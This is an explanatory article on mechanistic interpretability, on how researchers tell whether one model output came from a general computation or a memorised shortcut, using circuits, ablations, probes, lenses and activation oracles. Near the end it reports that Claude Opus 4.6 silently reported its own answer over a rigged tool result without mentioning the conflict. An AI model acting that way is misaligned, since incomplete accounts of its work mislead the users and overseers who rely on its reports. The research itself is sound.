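# Identifying which internal mechanism produced a particular output of a language model

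## The question and the parts of a model it refers to

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Its developers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes the steps the trained model uses to turn a question into an answer. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out those steps after training. One problem in the field is identifying the mechanism that produced a single output, meaning the chain of internal steps that led to it from a single input.

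A language model can produce the same correct answer through different mechanisms, so the answer alone doesn't show which one produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. It could also have reached it in one step, using a completion stored from a very similar sentence in training. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both mechanisms on this prompt, so a single answer can have more than one mechanism behind it.

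Researchers can distinguish the routes by using inputs on which they lead to different answers. Counting correct answers isn't enough, because a correct answer counts the same whichever route produced it. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the solution is to count the days. Nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. A hundred human participants did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals.

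To test whether recall explained the gap, Fascendini and colleagues showed each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Stronger memorisation of a riddle was associated with better odds of solving it (an odds ratio of 1.43) and worse odds of solving its twin (0.76). Which route a model took matters in practice because a stored answer that helps on one input can hurt on a similar one, and the first answer gives no sign of this. These are tendencies across many riddles, so we can't tell from them which correct solutions came from recall, and the models still solved about half the twins.

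The same pattern appears outside riddles. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work on factual questions that need an unstated middle step. When experimenters removed the direct associations between subject and final answer, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. In another study it covers, models solved arithmetic problems in a fixed template by treating every operation as if order didn't matter, and performance collapsed when the premises came in random order.

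### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and most interpretability work describes them in the terms that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and this vector, the embedding, starts off the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total. Each layer of the network takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

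x(next) = x + F(x)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters a layer and F is whatever the layer computes.

The layers alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately using many simple units called neurons. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then brings in a weighted mixture of their information. The Dallas prompt ends with the token "is", so "Dallas" can affect the next word only if attention heads carry information from its position to the final one.

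After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival, such as "Austin" minus "Sacramento".

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that it computes at some layer and position on a particular input. A question about one output is largely about activations, because the weights encode all of the model's mechanisms and only the activations differ from one prompt to the next.

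The additive design has a useful consequence. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and the logit for "Austin" splits into matching parts:

logit(Austin) = u · (e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …)

In this formula, u is the unembedding vector for "Austin", e is the embedding of the last token, each h is the contribution of one attention head at the last position, and each m is that of one MLP layer. (Models also rescale the vector along the way, which Elhage and colleagues set aside.) So an investigator can ask how much each component contributed directly to the answer. The sum does not show where a component got its own input, and tracing that input is most of the work. A head that contributes strongly to "Austin" could be passing on the result of a two-step inference or a stored completion.

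The first term of the sum is the shortest path through a transformer, from the embedding to the unembedding with no layer in between. Elhage and colleagues point out that this path can represent only statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A prediction that depends on tokens before the current one needs at least one attention head.

Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for describing the rest of the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) follows a common explanation, that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept across many of them. It uses features as its units instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for a recognisable property, such as a connection with Texas, and is active on few inputs. The notion is less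 settled than this definition suggests, and Lindsey and colleagues call it fuzzy.

The assumption that a model has a single residual stream is also starting to become outdated, because some newer designs run several streams in parallel and mix them between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to such models.

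### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How did the model do that?" can mean at least three things. It can be about an ability, such as whether the model reliably names state capitals, which tests of behaviour settle. It can be about a task, in which case the answer is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out the behaviour across a set of examples. Or it can be about one output on one input. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) calls the circuit for a task a "capability circuit" and the circuit for a single output a "query circuit".

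To find the circuit for a task, an investigator usually takes one connection in the model, replaces the signal it carries with the signal from a corrupted version of the prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The investigator repeats this over the whole dataset, averages the changes into a score for that connection, and keeps the connections with the highest scores. Because each score is an average over the dataset, the resulting circuit describes the task rather than any particular output.

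Finding a circuit for a single input is harder than finding one by averaging over a dataset. Wu and Barez tried the standard method on GPT-2 Small, an early model with 32,491 connections by their count. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, John hands something over, and the model has to supply "Mary". When circuits were limited to 1,000 connections, the one for the whole dataset recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while those for single sentences recovered less than half on average. Wu and Barez attribute part of this gap to noise in the scores, which averaging reduces. With a better search method, they found compact circuits for single inputs. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, 1.3% of a model's connections recovered about 60% of its performance on a question. This is encouraging, but it leaves much of each answer unexplained.

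It is tempting, then, to find the circuit for the task and assume that it also explains the answer at hand. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give strong reasons not to. They score a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a logit difference, and the baseline is the model with all the circuit's components disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition, so the model appears to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. When Rai and colleagues ran the same procedure on an equal mix of the two datasets, it returned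 one circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. An analyst could not tell from those scores that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

The same thing can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, each pair keeping the task fixed and changing its wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. Transfer worked in just one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in 7. In another model, Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on box questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced the Mary-and-John task prompt by prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits fall into two clusters according to the order of the names, so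 an average over both clusters describes neither very well.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from two different circuits that there are two mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for one simple copying task, while varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. Circuits that looked specialised for rare or common tokens also worked on one another's inputs, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency also gave different circuits, which suggests that the search picks one of many equivalent descriptions.

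Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from a memorised table under another. The same tests separated the two rules, so the method could detect a real difference. The contrast between these rules is close to that between working an answer out and recalling it, although the setting is much simpler than any commercial model.

I would not read these results as contradicting Rai and colleagues, whose main evidence is failure to transfer.

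The two findings are consistent if the test is transfer rather than appearance. Overlap between circuits is a poor guide even in Rai and colleagues' data, where the median overlap was 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

### Shallow and general routes

Investigators have three main tools for explaining a single answer. Probing tests whether the activations contain a piece of information, such as "Texas", by training a small classifier to read it from them. Activation patching tests whether the model uses that information, by replacing an activation with its value from another run and measuring how the output changes. An attribution graph traces the path of the computation for one prompt, showing how strongly tokens and features influenced one another and the answer within a more readable stand-in for the model.

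A joint review of this research, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not, directly, how it computes x + y. A path traced on one prompt therefore does not directly show whether the route is general or shallow. A general route gives right answers across the related inputs that the task covers, while a shallow one, such as a memorised pairing or reliance on some cue in the prompt, gives the right answer on that prompt but fails on related inputs.

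These definitions depend on which inputs count as related. A stored table of all sums of two single digits is general if the related inputs are single-digit additions, but shallow if they are all additions. An analyst who calls a route general therefore has to state which inputs the claim covers.

"Shallow" and "memorised" have different meanings. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" only for near-exact reproduction of text that a system has already seen, and warns against counting every correct recall as memorization. A model can know a fact in one direction and fail on the reverse. Its grasp of the fact is then shallow, whether or not it ever reproduces a training sentence.

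The two kinds of route are better thought of as ends of a scale. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for parts of a model's weights that serve many inputs and parts that serve few. They estimated how sharply the model's error responds to small changes in each direction of the weights, averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that many inputs share stand out in such an average, while those that matter only to individual memorised items largely cancel. Merullo and colleagues then removed the directions with little average effect from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and measured how much of its original performance survived:

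| Kind of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

Facts fall in the middle of the scale, which makes sense because a model has to store that Paris is the capital of France but can use the fact in new sentences. It is more surprising that mathematics ranks low. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or needs narrowly used directions to calculate precisely, which are very different explanations. The scale ranks kinds of task, so it cannot show where a particular answer falls.

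Memorisation and generalisation may not use separate mechanisms within a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised noisy training examples and found that the circuits for memorised answers overlapped heavily with the circuits for general ones, and seemed to contain them. If memorisation builds on the general mechanism, finding that mechanism active on a prompt is weak evidence that it decided the answer.

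## Stating the two routes so that they predict different things

No experiment can answer "did the model really work this out?" until someone turns it into two hypotheses that disagree about a result. For the Dallas prompt, the rivals are the two-step route through Texas and the stored completion, which bypasses Texas. Both predict "Austin", but they disagree about other things:

| Test | If the model took two steps | If it used a stored completion |
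|---|---|---|
| Contrast input: replace Dallas with a little-known Texan town | "Austin" again, provided the model knows the town's state | A wrong answer, or a much less confident one |
| Probe: try to read "Texas" from the activations | Texas is readable | Texas need not be readable |
| Patch: swap the activations that stand for Texas with those for California, taken from another run | "Sacramento" | Still "Austin" |
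| Attribution graph | A strong path from "Dallas" through Texas to "Austin" | A strong path from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin" |

A contrast input is an input changed in one respect so that the rival routes would produce different results. Here the investigator should also ask the model which state the town is in, because a failure caused by missing that fact would otherwise look like evidence that the route is missing. The probe is the weakest of the four tests. A model may represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", whether or not it uses that representation, so finding Texas there is only weak evidence against the stored completion. The patch is a stronger test because each hypothesis predicts a specific answer.

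It helps to write down the predictions before running any experiments. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an interpretation should predict behaviour on inputs that keep the supposed mechanism intact but break the competing shortcuts. Otherwise an explanation can look good because it fits the examples that suggested it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) applies the same logic to Claude, which had to use experimental results to describe the attention heads behind the well-known Mary-and-John task. Claude might have remembered the published descriptions instead, so the experimenters shuffled more and more of the results. This should make Claude's descriptions worse if it was using the results, but hardly affect them if it was relying on memory.

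### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests come first because they need little compute and no access to activations. The simplest is to remove a hint. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. If the model consistently fails without the hint, that is good evidence that the hint mattered. Success without the hint is harder to interpret, because a model that can solve the problem may still have copied the hint when it was there.

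Another test is to change a detail that should make no difference. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the idea an exact form. Let Π(x) be the part of an input x that the right answer depends on. A rule p is invariant if, for a training input x and any other input x′,

Π(x) = Π(x′) implies p(x) = p(x′)

So inputs that share the relevant part must get the same answer, whatever surrounds it. If the answer changes, something irrelevant influenced it, but an unchanged answer rules out only the influence of the detail that the investigator varied. *Measuring AI Reasoning* defines memorised retrieval as typically withstanding only small changes in wording, so thoroughly rewording the input tests for it better than swapping a name.

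An investigator can also hide details that should matter. In one *TempoBench* (2025) task, a model traces the behaviour of a machine from its description. Accuracy on individual steps fell from 59.8% with the whole input visible to 8.8% with a quarter of it visible, so the model was evidently using the description. On another task in the benchmark, the same change lowered accuracy only from 36.3% to 30.3%, which is much weaker evidence that the model was using the input.

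A fourth approach is to sort the questions by whether a shortcut could solve them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers of belief, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles every layer. The paper therefore counts the distinct events needed to settle the successive layers. In Hi-ToM, an existing benchmark, only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions needed four distinct events. In 85% of the 120, the right answer matched either the answer to a shorter version of the question or the object's actual location.

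You and colleagues then wrote questions that do need a separate event for each layer. Even among these, a simpler question sometimes has the same answer by coincidence. They call a question shortcut-solvable if its answer matches any of the following, and shortcut-resistant if it matches none:

- the answer to a shorter version of the question
- what the first or last person named believes
- the actual state of affairs

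The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B scored 64% and 56% on the shortcut-solvable questions with at least two layers, and both scored 10% on the shortcut-resistant ones.

If the general route succeeded equally often on both sets, it would account for only about one in six of the right answers on the shortcut-solvable questions. This estimate assumes that the sets are otherwise equally hard, which may not be true. But the errors also suggest that the models used the shortcut. At the fourth level, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were the right answer to a shorter version of the question.

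None of this identifies which right answers came from a shortcut. You et al. caution that their classification doesn't establish the minimum computation a respondent uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general point that many explanations can fit the same pattern of inputs and outputs.

Another problem with hint removal and contrast inputs is that they run the model on a second input. Suppose a model copies the hint when there is one and solves the problem when there isn't. It gets both versions right, so the test detects no shortcut, even though the original answer came from one. Such tests show what the model tends to do across related inputs, which may differ from what it did in the original run.

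*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places questions about interventions and questions about counterfactuals on different rungs of a ladder of causal claims. "Does changing A change B?" is about the effects of an intervention, while "For this input, would changing A have changed B?" is a counterfactual question and needs stronger evidence.

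You et al. get closer to the counterfactual by leaving the story unchanged and blocking the model's attention to one paragraph at a time. For correct answers, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question cut the answer's log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen. A drop of 12.1 nats makes the answer about 180,000 times less likely. For wrong answers that matched a shorter question, blocking that same paragraph had almost no effect, and blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter question usually had the largest effect. This is evidence about a particular answer, but it shows only which text the answer depended on, not how the model combined that text.

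### When either route would have been enough

Interventions on the original input have their own difficulty. Suppose the answer's logit would be 2 below its rival's with neither route active, and that each route adds 3 to the answer's logit relative to its rival's.

| Routes left active | Lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2 + 3 + 3 = 4 | Stands |
| Two-step route only | −2 + 3 = 1 | Stands |
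| Stored completion only | −2 + 3 = 1 | Stands |
| Neither | −2 | Flips |

Asking whether the answer would have changed without a route can miss a cause when another route can produce the same answer. In the table, ablating either route alone, meaning removing its contribution, leaves the answer unchanged. The test therefore implies that neither route caused the answer, which is wrong because ablating both changes it. This test is close to the theory of causation that the philosopher David Lewis published in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes as the best known of its kind. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability researchers mostly take such a theory for granted when they ablate a component and see what changes.

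Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when two causes are each enough to produce it. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Language models do at least combine routes. Mueller discusses a circuit that continues a numbered list with "4" in Pythia 70M, a small open model. One mechanism in the circuit promotes the next item in a sequence, and another copies elements that appeared earlier in the list.

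Recording the lead instead of the answer solves the problem in the table, since ablating either route lowers the lead from 4 to 1. Mueller grants that effects in neural networks are often additive in this way, and in 2024 knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But the problem returns if the contributions saturate. Suppose both routes feed a component that adds 6 when one or both are active. The lead is then 4 in either case, so ablating one route has no measured effect. The problem also returns if the analyst keeps only components whose effect passes some threshold, because that reduces the measured effect to a yes or no.

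Mueller does report evidence of a related pattern, preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have broken it. In a language model, some attention heads act as backups that take over when the main ones are ablated. Suppose the main route adds 6 to the lead and suppresses its backup, which adds 4 once the main route is gone. Ablating the main route lowers the lead only from 4 to 2, so the route appears to contribute 2 instead of 6. Ablating only the backup doesn't change the lead.

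Philosophical work on actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, offers a fix. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each sufficient to start the fire. Under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, the lightning counts as a cause because the fire would depend on it if the arsonist dropped no match. The same reasoning applies to the model. With the stored completion switched off, ablating the two-step route takes the lead from 1 to −2 and flips the answer. The same holds with the routes exchanged.

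If any contingency is allowed, though, Billy's late throw also counts as a cause, because whether the bottle shattered would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revised the definition. As *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains, the revised version lets an investigator hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. This suits neural networks well, because the investigator can record those values during the original run. In the preemption case, ablating the main route while holding the backup inactive, as it was in the original run, gives −2, which recovers the main route's full contribution of 6. In the overdetermined case, neither route alone qualifies as the cause of the answer, but the two together do.

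The overdetermined case therefore has two causes under one definition and one joint cause under the other, although every number in the table is the same under both. Hitchcock (2007) judged none of the many attempts to handle overdetermination and preemption entirely satisfactory. An analyst can avoid this dispute by reporting which ablations flip the answer instead of naming a single cause.

Adding a route where it was absent is a useful complement to removing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network in which A and B each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces every output, and so does one with only B, so choosing the smallest circuit can't decide between them. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 rules out the B-only circuit, which predicts 0 when the network outputs 1. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the A-only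 circuit in the same way. Mueller recommends both adding and removing routes. Still, adding a route shows what it can do, and only the activations in the original run can show that it was active there. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) adds that patching relies on the usually unstated assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit.

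Testing every on/off combination of two routes takes only four runs, but testing every combination of 20 components takes over a million. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires that any set of components containing the important ones be enough to reproduce the output on a given input. Since nobody can check every set, the method samples some ablations at random and searches for others that do the most damage. The search can find a hidden backup, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

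Mueller describes another failure of the simple criterion, in chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, showing that "Dallas" affected the model's representation of Texas, and that this representation affected "Austin", doesn't establish that "Austin" depended on "Dallas", which has to be tested from end to end.

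### Examples with a known route

To check whether a probe, patch or graph identifies the right route, researchers need outputs whose route they already know. One option is to set a network's weights by hand, as in the A-or-B example or the XOR network discussed later. This makes the route certain, but a method that succeeds on a few tidy components may not work on a large trained model. Mueller suggests building overdetermination and preemption into such toy models, which would at least make them harder tests.

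Researchers can also plant a shortcut in the training data, or train a model to follow different rules in different contexts. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. They planted a signal that always matched the right answer in training and broke the match at test time. In one design, the signal is z, the value of a hidden sub-expression that the model has to evaluate. The full calculation raises z to the fourth power and adds a second number, chosen in training to bring the total back to z. If z is 3, its fourth power is 81, whose last digit is 1, so the second number is 2 and the answer is 3. At test time the second number might be 5, which makes the right answer 6, while a model that copies z still gives 3.

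Models that saw the whole written calculation got 100% of the training-type problems right in this design but only 7.0% of the altered ones, on which they gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. Across six designs, the answer matched the signal on 69.7% to 99.3% of altered problems. A version of the model that saw only the current sub-problem, where the signal was not visible, got 87.3% of the altered problems right in the z design, so the intended rule was learnable.

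Yang and colleagues excluded variants in which the visible numbers gave away the signal, and they used the fourth power because several digits share the same result. But a model doesn't necessarily use a planted shortcut every time. In one design, 79.7% of the answers to altered problems matched the signal and 1.0% were right, so at least 19% came from something else. On a training-type problem, the signal and the rule agree, so the route behind any single answer has to be inferred from the model's behavior on other problems.

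A weaker planted link makes it more likely that both routes are present, because training images where the cue and class don't match reward the model for learning the real task too. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an image-classification dataset in which a cue appears with the right class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images, compared with 10% by chance.

Behavioural labels, such as the split used by You and colleagues, take the least work and are the only one of these options that applies directly to an existing commercial model, but they are also the least certain. The label "shortcut-solvable" describes the question, and a model may have answered it without using the shortcut. If shortcut-resistant questions are also harder, a detector that only picks up difficulty will match the labels and appear to identify the route.

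## Probing for the intermediate result

A model that reaches "Austin" in two steps has to represent Texas along the way, and one that works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step has to represent 21 and then 42 before it gets to 49. A model that recalls a memorised answer doesn't need these intermediate values. Probing tests whether they are present in the activations.

### Fitting and reading a probe

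The investigator starts by choosing an intermediate value that only the general route needs. The next step is to write many prompts for which the right value is already clear. For Texas, these would mention a wide range of cities, some Texan and some not, in varied sentences. The investigator runs the model on each prompt and saves the residual stream at every layer and at a few token positions, such as the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. For each combination of layer and position, a linear probe then computes

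p(Texas) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the saved activation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for Texan cities and close to 0 for the others. If w · h + b is 2, the probe gives Texas a probability of 0.88. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and add a constant, so it can do little computation of its own.

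The test set should contain only cities that were absent from the probe's training data, and Dallas should be one of them. Otherwise the probe could succeed by learning a list (Houston yes, Denver no). The investigator applies the probe to the Dallas prompt only after this test. The investigator should fix the layer and position in advance, because a search over dozens of combinations will usually turn up a good score by luck.

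### What a high or low score means

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, then train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only get them right by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

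Suppose a linear probe identifies a city's state 92% of the time and a label randomly assigned to it 30% of the time, so its selectivity is 62 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer might score 95% and 85%, for a selectivity of 10 points. The larger probe is more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model.

Control tasks need the same cities in training and testing, because a probe can't predict a random label for a city it hasn't seen. Holding out cities therefore prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising each city's label. But the embedding of "Dallas" may still contain some information about Texas before the model has computed anything, because Texan cities appear in similar texts. Fitting the same probe to the embeddings gives a baseline for how well it does with this information alone.

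A high score can also come from information that the model holds but doesn't use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example using the Jacobian lens, a readout that lists the words an activation tends to make the model say. The experimenters gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but unstated. In some trials the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. In others it had to continue the passage or notice a sentence in a different language.

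The name of the language was readable at similar rates in every task. When the experimenters replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still wrote fluent Spanish and detected the foreign sentence. A probe for "Spanish" would have worked equally well on the tasks where that representation made no difference.

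Failing to read out an intermediate result doesn't prove that it's absent either. In the same work, the model continued passages with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters. It broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the experimenters asked the model for the count. A linear probe can also miss a value that is present if the model encodes it nonlinearly, if it is at another layer or position, or if the probe's training set is too small.

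### Readouts that need no labelled examples of each concept

Fitting a probe requires the investigator to know what to look for. The logit lens is a much cheaper way to look around. It applies the model's unembedding matrix U to an activation from a middle layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

The norm function rescales the vector as the model would before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "Texas" ranks near the top in a middle layer, this suggests the model may have taken the two-step route. The method works best in late layers, because earlier layers may store the same information in different directions.

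The Jacobian lens tries to correct for this by multiplying h by a matrix J before the unembedding. J describes how small changes at that layer affect the final layers, averaged over a thousand prompts. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 became the top-ranked token about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only near the end. This order is better evidence than the presence of 21 alone, because a stored answer would not explain why the intermediate values appear in sequence. However, both lenses can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token.

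Patchscopes, a method Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to interpret its activations. The investigator copies an activation into a placeholder in a second prompt, which leads the model to express the activation's content in words. Researchers have used this method to look for bridge entities. It needs no training, but the wording of the second prompt can strongly affect the result.

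Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for this job. An activation oracle is a copy of the model, fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What is the secret word?" about activations in its prompt. If v is the activation under study and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, the method replaces h with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

so that v always arrives at the same length as h. The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about instructions that the original model had received, and others were yes/no questions about a text. Most asked for the words just before or after the activation, which needs no human labelling.

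Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on knowledge that appeared nowhere in the input. They fine-tuned some models to hint at a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given only the activations on a person's name, oracles recovered about 14% of these facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5.

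An oracle usually gives an answer whether or not the activation contains one. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, asked an oracle to predict the answers to sums before the model wrote them. It repeatedly answered 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369. They also compared identical phrases from two sets of runs, one with a complete problem and one with a measurement missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases. Many apparent successes may come from what they call text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that.

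Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a shorter account of the original work, raises the related worry that an oracle might infer that a user is Irish from several facts the model represents about the user, even if the model never made that inference. This is a serious problem for two-step questions, because an oracle that recovers "Dallas" from an activation can supply "Texas" from its own training.

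Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training data and fed in several layers at once, but their oracles still hallucinated often. On the secret-word task, accuracy rose from 46.6% for single answers to 94.3% when at least eight of ten samples had to agree, though only 19.4% of cases passed that filter. The filter can't catch errors that the oracle makes consistently, as with the sums. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes, so a probe still seems the better choice when the investigator already knows which value to look for.

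Natural language autoencoders do away with the question. In the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model turns an activation h into a short text and a second model turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both start from examples based on summaries that Claude wrote. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for texts that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, while the second learns to reconstruct more accurately. The measure of success is

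variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

One of their tests closely resembles the problem of explaining a single answer. The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 use a code tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The generated texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that value instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" active on the original problem. In another test, the experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation and used the difference to steer the model's rhyme. This worked about half the time.

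These texts also contain invented details, such as quotations from lines that weren't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But they could only check claims about the input text, so the error rate is unknown for the claims that matter here, which are about what the model was computing.

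A good reconstruction score also doesn't guarantee that the text mentions the intermediate value. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the Jacobian lens never captured more than 10% of an activation's variance, yet swapping concepts within the captured part often changed the answers to two-step questions. An explanation could miss such a part and still score 0.8.

### Probing for the shortcut itself

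An investigator can also look for signs that the model took a shallow route to its answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) built 155 families of four physics problems. The problems in a family differ only in an irrelevant detail or the choice of units, and a computer algebra system confirms that they have the same answer. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 36 J every time, but its log-probability for that answer fell by 1.03 nats between the first version and the last, which means the probability fell to about a third.

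Mishra and colleagues define a family's sensitivity as the largest such drop:

sensitivity = max over j of [log p(answer | base version) − log p(answer | version j)]

A family counts as sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5 nats, a threshold fixed before any probe was trained. By this standard, 50.0% of 140 families were sensitive for Qwen and 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the largest drops occurred when an irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. For example, placing a torque of 6.9 N·m beside a problem whose answer is 6.928 N·m gave a drop of 10.03 nats.

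That example also shows a weakness of the measure. Qwen got all four versions of the torque problem wrong, and the right answer's log-probability was already −45.5 before the drop, so the model had effectively no chance of giving it. The label therefore shows that a detail influenced the model's confidence, but not whether a correct answer came from a shortcut.

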